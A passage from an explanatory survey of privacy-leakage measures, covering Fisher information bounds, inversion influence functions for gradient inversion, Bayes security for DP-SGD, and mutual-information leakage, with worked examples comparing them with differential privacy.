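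A limit of 15 for a number between 0 and 1 also shows two weaknesses of this measure. First, the bound doesn't apply to biased guesses. An attacker who ignores the release and always guesses 0.5 is off by only 0.4. Second, Fisher information measures only the effect of small changes to the record, so it doesn't capture what the release reveals about the number's overall range. The second number is almost certainly above 0.5, since the curve's output would otherwise be at most one half. An attacker could therefore guess 0.75 and be off by only 0.15.

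The answer also varies from person to person. For someone whose second number is 0.5, the slope is 5, and an unbiased guess of that number could have a standard deviation as low as 0.02. The second number is therefore the most exposed one in this record, although it seemed safe in the first.

### Fisher information in private training

Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, applied this measure to individual training examples. They assume an attacker who knows all the other records, so only the target's clipped gradient matters in each step of DP-SGD. The information from successive steps adds up, and averaging over several training runs gives an estimate for the whole procedure. The derivatives have to exist everywhere, so the team replaced ReLU and ordinary clipping with smooth functions. The method takes a lot of computation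 because it requires second derivatives for every example.

The first test added noise to a trained model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. According to a bound derived from the worst-case guarantee, an unbiased attack would have a mean squared error of at least 0.02 per pixel. The Fisher bound was above 1 for all 12,665 images, and Guo and colleagues treated a bound of 1 as perfect privacy. Bourne and Allison rightly object that a uniform mid-grey guess has an error of at most 0.25. The Fisher bound shows only that unbiased attacks would fail, and an attacker has no reason to avoid bias.

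The Fisher values were more useful for ranking images. Guo and colleagues cut the noise to a thousandth of its previous level and attacked every image in 10,000 trials. The attack perfectly recovered the images with the most Fisher information and failed on those with the least. For some images the attack's error was lower than the bound allowed, probably because the attack was biased.

In a network trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, the images with the most Fisher information were hard even for people to classify, while those with the least were typical of their class. Individual epsilons follow a similar pattern. Fisher values depend on the protected data, so an organisation should keep them secret.

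### When repetition helps an attacker

An attacker who doesn't know the other records has to separate the target's contribution from everyone else's. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates*, account for this by treating the other data as further unknowns. If $\theta$ is the value the attacker wants and $\eta$ stands for everything else, the useful information about $\theta$ is

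$$I_{\text{eff}}=I_{\theta\theta}-I_{\theta\eta}\,I_{\eta\eta}^{\dagger}\,I_{\eta\theta}.$$

The subtracted term removes any change in the release that the other unknowns could equally well have caused. The dagger marks a generalised inverse.

Suppose a company publishes the noisy total of its employees' salaries every month, and an attacker wants to know Anna's. As long as the salaries stay the same, averaging the totals removes noise but gives the attacker no useful information about how much of the total is Anna's, however many totals are published. If the company then publishes a total without Anna, the attacker can estimate her salary by subtracting it from the earlier ones. Further releases of either total improve the estimate only by reducing the noise.

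Publishing different statistics about the same people can also help someone work out their data. If two people's ages add up to 70 and the squares of their ages add up to 2,500, they must be 30 and 40. Statistics that treat everyone alike still can't show who is 30 and who is 40.

Under a fixed privacy budget, making more releases requires more noise in each. Suppose the company divides its budget among 100 copies of each total. With Gaussian differential privacy, each copy gets a tenth of the total $\mu$ and needs ten times the noise. Averaging the 100 copies cancels that factor, so the attacker is no better off than with one release. If the company instead adds up values of epsilon, each copy needs at least 100 times the noise, and averaging removes only a factor of ten. The attacker and an honest analyst then both face at least ten times the error of a single release.

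Zhang, Campbell and colleagues present their results as a local benchmark for unbiased estimates, and state that the results don't guarantee protection against arbitrary attackers. Unlike a total epsilon, the benchmark can show which additional statistic would expose someone.

### Predicting how well gradient inversion will work

The inversion influence function estimates how far noise in a gradient would move the image that an attacker recovers from it. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*. They assume an ideal attacker who always finds the image whose gradient is closest to the observed one, and who would recover the image exactly if there were no noise. A small disturbance $\delta$ in the gradient then moves the recovered image by a distance of about

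$$\big\lVert (J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top\delta\big\rVert .$$

For independent Gaussian noise, the average squared distance is $s^2$ times the sum of $1/\lambda$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $J^\top J$. This is the Cramér–Rao lower bound on the total squared error, so the ideal attack does as well as any unbiased attack can when the noise is small. An eigenvalue is small when changing the image along its eigenvector barely alters the gradient, and noise then causes a large reconstruction error in that direction.

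The team compared the estimate with two gradient inversion attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a linear model and an 18-layer network. They also tested it on ImageNet photographs with a 152-layer network, and on text with the language models BERT and GPT-2. A simpler lower bound on the estimate tracked the measured errors in most settings, more closely for the linear model than for the 18-layer network. On CIFAR-10, the attacks did worse than predicted, which could mean that the estimate is too pessimistic or that better attacks exist.

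A client could calculate this estimate before sending a gradient, without running an attack. The calculation covers only single examples because the team assumed that an attacker could isolate one example's gradient from a batch.

The experiments also showed that the direction of the noise matters as much as its amount. In a small convolutional network, the largest eigenvalues were at least 100 times the smallest, so equal amounts of noise left some images fully recoverable and ruined others, depending on the noise's direction. On MNIST, the squared error was close to inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, which matches the theory.

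### Security for one kind of secret

Bayes security combines an average with a worst case. It averages an attacker's success over the mechanism's outputs, then takes the maximum over everything the attacker might believe beforehand. If the attacker guesses a secret correctly with probability $p_0$ without the release and $p_1$ with it, the advantage is $(p_1-p_0)/(1-p_0)$. Bayes security is

$$\beta^*=1-\max\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

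A value of 1 means the release never helps the attacker, and 0 means it can reveal the secret completely. Leakage is always greatest when the attacker is choosing between two equally likely values, so an analyst only needs to find the pair that is easiest to tell apart.

In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) calculated this for attackers who know the other records and see every training step. They define membership inference as deciding which of two or more known records the trainer used. Suppose the trainer takes one step with a $\sigma$ of 1 and puts every record in the batch. The clipped gradients of two records can be up to $2C$ apart, which is two standard deviations of the noise. At that distance, an attacker can guess correctly 84% of the time, so $\beta^*$ is 0.32.

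An attacker who wants one attribute already knows the rest of the record. If changing a patient's HIV status moves the clipped gradient by only $0.2C$, the attacker guesses correctly 54% of the time, and $\beta^*$ is 0.92. Against this attacker, a trainer could therefore use less noise and get a more accurate model. Cherubin and colleagues also found that DP-SGD protected attributes much better than membership on census records and customer purchase data.

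The bound on attribute inference depends on the data, because computing it requires knowing how much each attribute can change the gradient. For membership inference, the calculation gave results close to those of numerical accountants and was orders of magnitude faster. It approximates the distribution of the noisy gradients as a single Gaussian, which is less accurate when there is little noise.

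A high $\beta^*$ still allows rare but serious leaks. It limits the gap between an attacker's true and false positive rates to $1-\beta^*$. With a $\beta^*$ of 0.92, an attacker might identify 8% of the patients who have HIV while wrongly flagging almost no one else.

### Bits about a dataset and bits about a person

According to du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, differential privacy gives neither a guarantee nor an intuition about how much information a release reveals. They proved that a differentially private release can leak any number of bits on average if the dataset is large enough, however small epsilon is.

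A noisy count illustrates the theorem. Suppose a country of a million people publishes how many have some condition, adding Laplace noise to get an epsilon of 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people. Suppose the attacker knows the true count is a multiple of 100 and considers every multiple equally likely. Rounding the published figure to the nearest multiple gives the exact count 99.3% of the time. There are 10,001 possible counts, so the release reveals about 13 bits of information. With ten million people it would reveal about 17 bits. The amount revealed grows with the population even though epsilon stays at 0.1.

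The example assumes a strange link between people's records, but the leak can also grow without one. If each of the million people independently had a 50% probability of having the condition, the count would still reveal about 5 bits.

These bits describe the total. For an attacker who knows everyone else's record, the release can reveal at most $0.1/\ln 2$, or 0.14 bits, about the last person. In the example it reveals nothing about that person, because only one answer would make the total a multiple of 100. Differential privacy therefore bounds mutual information when it is measured between the release and one record, given all the others.

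An attacker who knows nobody's record can still learn a lot about a particular person. If the published count is close to 900,000 out of a million, the attacker's estimate of the probability that Anna has the condition rises from 50% to 90%. But this estimate is based on how common the condition is in the population, which a count of the other 999,999 people would have revealed almost as well.

The theorem should worry an organisation that wants to hide a fact about its whole dataset, but it is not a good argument that differential privacy fails individuals. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz propose a stricter condition, information privacy, which implies differential privacy and also limits average leakage. But limiting what a release reveals about the entire dataset also limits what honest researchers can learn from it.

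### The people an average leaves out

The best argument for average-case measures is that they distinguish between releases that have the same epsilon. For example, an unprotected gradient has an infinite epsilon at every batch size, but large batches are much harder to invert, and an average error can show this difference. Average-case measures can also account for real uncertainty about the data, which differential privacy leaves out by design.

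The main drawback of average-case measures is that the average can look good even when some people have almost no protection. Zhang, Hong and colleagues added noise of the same variance, 0.001, to the gradients of different MNIST images and then tried to reconstruct them. The errors varied widely around an average that suggested reasonable protection. Many images were much more exposed than the average, and some digits were clearly less protected than others. In Bourne and Allison's tests with at most 0.72 bits of leakage, between 9% and 40% of individual images had errors below the lower limit that holds for the average. Some of those images were probably easy to guess without the model because they were close to the average image.

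Two mechanisms can leak the same amount on average but have very different worst cases. Suppose every record consists of 1,000 random bits. One mechanism reveals a single bit of each record, while another publishes each record in full with probability 0.001. Both leak one bit per record on average, but the second can reveal someone's entire record. Under differential privacy, the second mechanism has a $\delta$ of 0.001, which is far too large for a dataset of thousands of people.

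Adding up the average leakages of separate releases can also be misleading. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a 50% chance of having some condition, independently of each other. One release shows whether their diagnoses match, and another gives Ben's diagnosis. Each release alone has zero mutual information with Anna's diagnosis, but together they reveal it. The total is wrong because Anna's diagnosis stays hidden in the first release only while Ben's is unknown.

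Bourne and Allison avoid this error by assuming the attacker already knows the other records, so the first release counts as one full bit about Anna. Guo and colleagues make the same assumption, so their totals also remain valid when a later release exposes someone else's data. Both methods average over what the target's record might contain or over the mechanism's noise, but they keep differential privacy's worst-case assumption about the other records.
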